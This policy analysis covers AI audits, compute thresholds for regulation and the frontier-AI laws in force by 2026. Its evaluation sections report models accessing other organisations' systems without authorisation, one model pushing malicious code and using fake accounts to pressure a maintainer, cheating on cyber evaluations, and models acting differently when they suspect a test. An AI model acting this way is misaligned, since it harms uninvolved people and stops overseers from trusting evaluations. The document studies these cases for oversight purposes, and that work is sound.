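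The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) went further. It called on the government to mandate access to the technical infrastructure of potentially consequential AI systems, with different levels of visibility, and recommended that officials scrutinise contract terms that forbid audits. Anthropic favoured vetting too, and thought companies could share simple results, such as whether a model had passed, much more widely than access. But it left the vetting process to be worked out, and if Ostrel does the vetting, it can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it.

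### Independence

ARC had worked closely with Anthropic since November 2022 to assess whether its models could "survive and spread" by replicating themselves and acquiring resources without human help. The work required skill at *elicitation*, or getting a model to show abilities it does not display by default. Anthropic concluded that auditors still relied heavily on the labs' own staff, who knew best how to get results from their models. This reliance took up a lot of the staff's time and meant that the company was helping to audit itself.

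OpenAI's outside testers depended on the company in a different way. It chose them, gave them early access, and evaluated and validated their results itself. This doesn't show that the testers held back. But if Ostrel did the same and one tester reported that Teal could write working malware, Ostrel would decide whether the finding was valid and what to do about it.

NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that developers might avoid rigorous auditors and hire more superficial ones. An auditor who wants more paid work from Ostrel has a reason to be lenient. Goodman adds that non-disclosure agreements can stop red teamers from telling the public what they found. Anthropic saw such agreements as a way to make audits possible, because a company will show more to an auditor it trusts to keep secrets.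 A law could satisfy both concerns by keeping the technical details confidential while guaranteeing the auditor's right to report serious findings to a regulator.

The staff exchanges Anthropic suggested would work in both directions and spread the rare skill of elicitation. An auditor working in Ostrel's office could also examine the model without taking the weights away. The exchanges would do less for independence, because after six months with Ostrel's engineers the auditor may understand Teal very well but also hope for a job at Ostrel. Anthropic accepted that the exchanges would raise their own conflicts of interest.

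Another option was to certify auditors. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audit services, told NTIA that certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". It also thought auditors facing that liability should keep as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. That makes sense for checking whether Ostrel followed its written procedure, but it could be harmful when assessing dangerous capabilities, because the most important questions there have uncertain answers and a cautious auditor would avoid them.

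Strict rules on independence could also exclude the few people who knew how to do the work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire auditors without conflicts of interest, which can include services the auditor provided to the platform in the previous 12 months. If the US had copied this rule for AI in 2023 and counted joint research as a service, ARC might not have been allowed to audit Anthropic. Goodman notes that overly strict credential requirements could also reduce the supply of evaluators.

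Government testers would avoid much of this, because Ostrel would neither choose nor pay them. NTIA wanted the government to be able to conduct evaluations itself and back up private auditors. NIST's testing of private companies' facial recognition systems was a good precedent. It has run since 2002 and has found differences in accuracy by race and gender. Facial recognition is easier to test, though, because a match is either right or wrong. In 2023, a government laboratory would still have needed the developers' help with elicitation.

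### Too early, or overdue?

The case against an early mandate is that companies would meet the requirement without testing their models properly. If Congress had required every frontier developer to commission an outside audit from January 2024, Ostrel could have hired an inexperienced firm to run MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, together with BBQ and a toxicity test. Teal could have done well and received a certificate without anyone testing it for hacking. The public would then arguably be worse off than with no audit, because a hospital might trust the certificate.

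Businesses also had practical objections. Goodman cites the US Chamber of Commerce, which estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and HRPA, which commented on AI in employment and said there were no mature, auditable standards for bias. The cost is a serious objection for a firm with 40 employees that sells a CV filter, but a minor one for a company that has spent tens of millions on a single model.

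GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also worried about auditors who only "tick boxes", but it still wanted the law to require third-party audits of foundation models before and after deployment. It told NTIA that effective audits needed independent experts with access to the models and strong incentives to find flaws, and admitted that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models.

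The argument for requiring audits anyway is that there may never be enough auditors unless a requirement creates demand for them. Few students will train for a profession without jobs. Protofect, another commenter, told NTIA that companies had little incentive to commission external audits unless the law, clients or partners demanded them. NTIA largely accepted this reasoning. It thought that requirements, "where warranted", would encourage better evaluation systems, and that market demand could show students there was a career in the work.

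Financial auditing offers some support. In the 1930s, Congress made independent audits a condition of selling securities to the public, which greatly increased the demand for accountants. But accountants already knew how to check a balance sheet. AI auditors in 2023 were still working out what to measure, and a legal duty could increase demand for their work much faster than they could learn how to do it.

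ARC, which had more experience of this kind of testing than almost anyone, asked for something in between. It thought it "could be important" for lawmakers to require developers to measure dangerous capabilities before training or deploying models much more capable than existing ones. Such a requirement would not by itself oblige a model to pass. ARC also accepted that developers would sometimes have to test internally, because they could not easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In that case, it wanted them to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they were testing for, how, and what they would do if they found one.

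Congress could have imposed ARC's duties in 2023 because they do not depend on an agreed standard. The publication requirement would also have made box-ticking easier to spot. Ostrel could still have tested badly, but outsiders would have had something specific to criticise, and the next company would have found it harder to test badly too.

### What happened without a general mandate

A testing profession did form without a general legal duty. The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the US placed a counterpart at NIST in February 2024. According to AISI, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year, before the models were deployed. AISI later described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In its first two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems. Private firms also entered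 the field, including Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities.

This counts against the claim that a testing profession cannot develop without a mandate. It does not show that the market produced one, since governments paid for much of the expertise. Anthropic's 2023 request for public money therefore seems to have been sensible. The companies also controlled testers' access for much of this period, and the experience of ARC's evaluation team shows how little testers could rely on getting it.

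That team became METR, an independent organisation. It had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Other evaluators also seemed to have little access. Anthropic had called ARC its "independent auditing partner" in June 2023, but no law required it to continue the partnership. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported a federal proposal to make developers report red-team results and safety measures to the government, which would have kept officials informed even when outside testers were not.

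METR's access had improved by the summer of 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and had disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it found them because it was preparing to show its work to an outsider. External scrutiny can bring this benefit even if the outsider's test is imperfect.

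The same incidents support the people who feared unqualified testers. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A careless audit in 2023 might have missed a danger or leaked a model, but with the models of 2026 it can also cause an attack on someone uninvolved. A legal duty to admit testers now has to include standards for how they contain the model.

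### Better tests of what models can do

Tests of dangerous capabilities have improved a great deal since Anthropic complained about multiple-choice questions. AISI now uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called "The Last Ones". AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

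By December AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time they finished a run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, a result that would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%.

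A result like this is far more informative than a quiz score, because the model carried out the dangerous task instead of answering questions about it. The test is also close to the one ARC had wanted. AISI reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public can do with them. They are better evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two other reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

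Irregular, the private evaluator, found a similar improvement with its own tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best. Still, two separate groups using different tests found that hacking ability had risen sharply, whereas in 2023 hardly anyone could provide a second opinion.

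Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to break into Zero Energy, or it may have needed more time. AISI has found that an agent's measured capability changes when the limit on its computing power is raised. A regulator who wants comparable results therefore has to fix that limit, but a rich attacker can exceed it. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, and evaluators have to read the transcripts to detect this.

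AISI's April range was a demanding test when Mythos Preview first completed it, and eight months later two models were reliably beating a much harder one. If Congress had written a particular test into law in 2023, developers would now be complying with a nearly useless requirement. This supports Anthropic's warning against static standards. It is a much weaker argument against requiring tests at all, because a regulator can require developers to give competent testers access and let those testers choose current methods.

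### Models that notice the test

Progress has been slower in testing what a model *will* do than what it can do. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a study of three Claude models, described tests of whether a model will misbehave as "still nascent". A model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested.

An accident in July 2026 gave unusually good evidence on this. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of its 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the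 maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine whether the model could be excused because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

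They advised treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because in the original incident the belief was false and the people were real. A developer who dismisses every failure in which the model mentions a test would have dismissed that one.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An evaluator could look only at the runs in which the model never mentions a test. If it attacks as often as its predecessor in those runs, the training has probably not helped much. But a model can act on a suspicion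 without writing it down, so a low attack rate in those runs would not prove that the training worked.

The problem affects more than one model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

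Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al.) described a setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. It still listed evaluation awareness as a limitation. The same month, AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

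The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release can no longer be the centre of efforts to control these models. It favours releasing them in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. OpenAI had made part of this point in 2023, when it wrote that assessments should allow for how systems might evolve over time. Anthropic's proposed mandate for red teaming applied only before release. Had Congress adopted it, Ostrel's testers would have finished their work when Teal was released to its first customers, although a model is much less likely to mistake customers' requests for a test.

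## What should trigger a duty: computing power, capability or use

A law that makes developers register, test or license models has to say which models it covers. The companies that wrote to NTIA suggested three triggers: how much computing power goes into training a model, what tests show it can do, and what people use it for. The choice also determines when a regulator can act. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will need. The developer can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists, and may never learn of all the uses customers find for it.

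Anthropic suggested 10^26 FLOP "or higher" as a plausible threshold for registering a training run, though it wanted more research on the exact cutoff. It also suggested that a run of at least 10^26 FLOP could be grounds for an audit or assessment until better evaluations existed. OpenAI gave no number, but wrote that its approach required a "unique scale of computing resources" and that this was a promising basis for extra duties on "actors like us". Read literally, this would tie the duties to a company's computing power rather than the amount used for any one model.

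Anthropic's main proposal, however, was to regulate models by what they can do. To measure persuasiveness, for instance, researchers could check whether a model significantly changes the beliefs of a varied sample of people. OpenAI's proposed licence also depended on capability, covering models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Its threshold would rise whenever a developer showed that a more capable model was safe, whereas Anthropic's would stay fixed until someone revised it.

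Google wanted duties to depend on the risk of the application, with existing regulators supervising their own industries. NTIA's final position was closest to Google's. In the agency's 2024 report, Goodman recommended identifying high-risk systems through assessments "tailored to deployment and use contexts", and none of her eight recommendations sets a compute threshold.

### The arithmetic of 10^26

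Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training text, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (another name for a weight) to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

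Suppose Ostrel's model Teal has one trillion parameters and Ostrel trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used to train AI models.

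Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If Teal used a tenth of its parameters for each token, Ostrel could train it on ten times as much text before reaching 10^26.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip in 2023, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 25,000 of these chips would need 21 weeks to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would need much longer, because chips rarely run at full speed during training. A developer would not use this much computing power by accident, and a cloud provider's bills would show the use.

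The figure is a total number of calculations. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* mistakenly describes the threshold as 100 septillion calculations "each second", which would exempt every computer in the world.

### What the line covered then and covers now

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most public figures are estimates. These come from Epoch AI, which gives most of them a confidence rating.

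| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | No label |

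When Epoch AI has to infer compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model could be above or below Anthropic's threshold.

Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so in June 2023 the threshold covered no publicly known model, and Anthropic was proposing a duty for the next generation. The first known model to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A small office could keep a register of 30 training runs but would struggle to examine 200 models for licences.

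Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to GPT-4 would have crossed the threshold after about a year, but Grok-3 took almost two years, and many of the best models stayed below it. Up to September 2025, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

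Better evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The totals include computing done after the main training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

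McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on a computing threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expected this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains models more efficiently. The disclosure is good publicity for that efficiency, but it also gave competitors information that AI companies normally keep secret, and it supports a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

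### How well compute tracks capability

Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text. Particular abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. A regulator who knows only that Teal is ten times bigger than its predecessor can expect it to be better but cannot tell whether it has learned to hack.

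The relationship also weakens over time as developers find better training methods. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held from June 2023 to December 2026, a developer could then match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24, roughly 25 times fewer and below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

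Small developers may not get the full benefit of new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. This partly supports compute thresholds, because the developers who gain most from new methods would be those already training large models.

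Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements can raise performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute, they recommended counting only the main run, which is simpler to measure. That was more reasonable in early 2024 than it is now. From about September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute to teach models to reason, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut the main run's compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

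GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If the table's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, both models were below Anthropic's threshold of 10^26. But Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost nearly as much as Grok 4, which would probably put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. In that case, a regulator using the threshold would have registered GPT-4.5 but might have missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so compute may become a better guide to capability again.

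In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, so the small model benefits from computing that does not appear in its own total. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about efficiency, attributes part of the gains in the Chinese models Qwen and R1 to distillation or data labelling. How much of the larger model's computing to count is partly a policy choice, and Epoch AI leaves the question open.

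Users can also make a model more capable without changing its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best answer.

Large models can also perform worse than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Compute is therefore a good way to separate models that differ a thousandfold, especially if they date from the same year, but it is unreliable for ranking models within a factor of ten of each other. Most of the competition at the frontier falls within that range.

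### Two models, three triggers

Suppose Ostrel trains two more models. Wren has 50 billion parameters, and Ostrel trains it on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ostrel then uses another 10^24 FLOP to teach it to solve hacking exercises, with Teal supplying many of the solutions. Wren breaks into a practice network in seven out of ten attempts. Heron is a huge model that Ostrel trains on satellite images and weather records, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It forecasts storms well but cannot write code.

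| Trigger | Wren | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| Capability tests for every model | Covered | Tested, then cleared |
| OpenAI's licence | Probably missed | Probably not covered |
| Risk of the use | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |
| 10^26 FLOP, then capability tests | Not covered | Tested, then cleared |

The compute trigger misclassifies both models. Wren's total is 7 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the EU's line. Counting the solutions Teal wrote would add only 2 × 10^24 for a trillion tokens, since writing takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the regulator also counted Teal's own training, Wren would be over 10^26, but so would a student's small project that used a few thousand of Teal's answers.

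A capability test classifies both models correctly, provided that someone runs it. Anthropic wanted to test "all models" against its risk threshold, which would include Wren but also thousands of models from universities and hobbyists. OpenAI's licence would be required before training, when Ostrel would have to predict what Wren could do. Ostrel would probably expect Wren to be weaker than Teal because it uses a seventeenth of the compute, and so would not apply for a licence.

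Under the use trigger, duties depend on who the customers are. A game studio that uses Wren to find bugs in its own software would have few duties, and a criminal who obtained Wren would ignore them. Heron would have few duties at a television station and many at an air traffic control centre, where a bad forecast could endanger aircraft. Tests for hacking or weapons capabilities would not reveal that risk, so Heron is harmless only in the narrow sense that those tests measure. This is a good reason to keep Google's approach alongside the others, whatever rule applies to frontier models.

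### Does a filter resolve Anthropic's contradiction?

Anthropic seemed to contradict itself on computing thresholds. When NTIA asked how to decide which systems accountability measures should cover, Anthropic rejected "size or computing thresholds", saying they change rapidly as the technology advances. It proposed evaluating the capabilities of models "of any size" instead, but then used a computing threshold for registration.

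Most of the contradiction disappears when we consider what each duty involves. Registration comes before training, when there is no model to test and possibly no customer, so compute is the only one of the three triggers a regulator can measure. Requiring registration unnecessarily also does little harm. If Ostrel has to register Heron, it fills in a form and carries on. Venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the 10^26 threshold by asking, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" His worry is reasonable for a ban or a slow licensing process, but registration would not stop anyone from training the model.

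Anthropic warned that broad regulations based primarily on compute or dataset size would cover too many models or too few. But it did not rule out compute as a first step, and it called its own figure a rough proxy.

Later work developed this into a two-stage system. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then capability evaluations to decide what safeguards they need. A regulator could require some precautions at the first stage if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions that cannot replace one another. There is also a legal argument for using a numerical threshold at the first stage. The law firm Cravath warns that a qualitative test with several parts would create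 too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

With the filter, tests can clear a large model that turns out to be harmless, like Heron, but they miss a small dangerous one, like Wren, because nobody has to test it. A 10^26 filter therefore does not meet Anthropic's aim of evaluating models of any size. Specialised models were a gap from the start. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

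Lowering the threshold would help. The article suggests a safety buffer, meaning a threshold low enough to allow for improvements after training. If those improvements are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator worried about models in the class of 10^26 should start looking at 10^25. But Wren would still fall below the threshold, and one low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary models. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold over time. Falling costs bring less wealthy developers over it, and experience may show that models of a certain size pose little risk.

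OpenAI's phrase "actors like us" suggests a better solution for Wren. Congress could use compute to identify companies, and require any company that had trained one very large model to test all its capable models, whatever their size. Ostrel would have to test Wren because it had trained Teal. A start-up with only small models would remain outside the rule, so a regulator would still need the power to add individual models. The EU gave its Commission this power for models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above its compute threshold. But someone would first have to notice the model, and a developer could delay that for a long time by keeping the model private.

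### Thresholds in later rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold partly addressed the problem of small specialised models. The order also let the Commerce Department update the figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

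Laws in California and New York set the line at 10^26, while the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that crosses either line will "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies", writes Clark (2024), another Anthropic co-founder, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. Every model in the table above is over the EU's line, including GPT-4, but only the two Grok models are clearly over the American one. The EU's total explicitly includes the computing that developers use to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms improve.

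The federal government has since turned to capability as a trigger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This is close to what Anthropic wanted in 2023, though only for one kind of danger. Classifying the tests makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass or deliberately fail them. It also makes it harder for developers to predict whether the government will cover their models, the kind of uncertainty Cravath warned about.

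None of these rules cites the 2023 comments as the source of its threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes Biden's order and SB 1047 as "in line with" earlier proposals to set the threshold above existing models, some of which named 10^26 and others 10^27. This agreement does not show that the proposals influenced either rule. Anyone who wanted a round number just above GPT-4 would probably have chosen 10^26, and the leading developers were talking to the White House directly by July 2023, so it did not need NTIA's docket to learn what Anthropic thought. Anthropic's comment also did not include a separate threshold for biological models.

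The EU's figure is a tenth of Anthropic's and clearly did not come from it. Anthropic's connection to California's threshold is firmer but came later. The company supported SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and described the law's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. But that number had already appeared in a federal order and in SB 1047, and either is a likelier source than the comment Anthropic sent to NTIA two years earlier.

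## Which proposed duties became law, and what the companies then supported

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to test, register or license frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties for about a year, and states and the European Union later made other duties binding. Most of these duties were weaker than those Anthropic and Microsoft had proposed.

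| Proposed duty | Voluntary promise | Binding in the US | Binding in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | White House, July 2023 | Not in federal, California or New York law | Through a code of practice, with exceptions |
| Disclosure of test results | White House, July 2023 | To the federal government until January 2025; to the public in California since January 2026 | To the regulator |
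| Registration of training runs | No common promise | Federal reports until January 2025 | Notice that a model will cross the threshold |
| Licensing | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | Anthropic, September 2026 | Illinois, signed July 2026 | No separate duty |

### Outside red teaming

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The promise covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and there was no penalty for breaking it. The companies intended it to last until regulations on much the same issues took effect.

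Biden's order made part of this promise binding. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to give the government the results of relevant red-team tests. It did not require them to hire outside testers, so Ostrel, the invented developer from earlier sections, could have complied by reporting tests of its model Teal done only by its own staff. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty.

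Anthropic had wanted outside red teaming to be a condition of release, but neither California nor New York has since made it one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", so a developer can comply without using any.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, though the testers may be the provider's own employees. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds independent outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

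Signatories do not need outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search. The second exception addresses the shortage of testers that worried Anthropic in 2023 without postponing the duty for everyone. Ostrel would have to search for testers before using this exception.

### Disclosure of test results

The most successful of Anthropic's 2023 requests has been the duty to disclose evaluations. Companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests and limitations. Biden's order required reports only to the government. SB 53 then required public disclosure, starting on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

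Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

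Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers who already publish the required information in system or model cards comply by doing so. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which published such documents before the law, the main change was that they were no longer free to stop. The law does less to improve the tests themselves. Companies can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

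One provision of SB 53 covers a gap in Anthropic's 2023 risk threshold, which would have let Ostrel keep a dangerous model for its own staff. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Ostrel could still use the model internally, but it would have to report the risks it had found.

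California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million in Europe for the same failure that could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

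New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

### Registration of training runs

Biden's order required something close to the registry Anthropic had proposed. Developers above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, how they were protecting those runs, and who held the resulting weights. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required these reports regularly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

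No US law has replaced this duty. SB 53 applies mainly when a developer releases a model or uses it internally, so California may not learn of a large training run until it is over. The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the AI Act's compute threshold, which can happen before training finishes. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, whereas Anthropic had wanted its registry to be confidential.

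Anthropic seems to have dropped the idea of a registry of training runs. The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June, does not include one among developers' duties. It would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. These reports would contain far more about a model's dangers than a registry entry could, but they would come after training, when regulators have less time to prepare.

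### Licensing

Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get permission before they train or release a general-purpose model. The licensing framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which Microsoft's Brad Smith had praised, never became law. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but they would have left the initial judgement of that risk to the developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York dropped the ban when it amended the RAISE Act.

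Even without a licensing law, the federal government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A licensing law would at least have set out what the companies had to show and how to appeal. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the first intervention permanently damaged relations with US allies, and that a formal power, open to quick challenge in court, would be much better.

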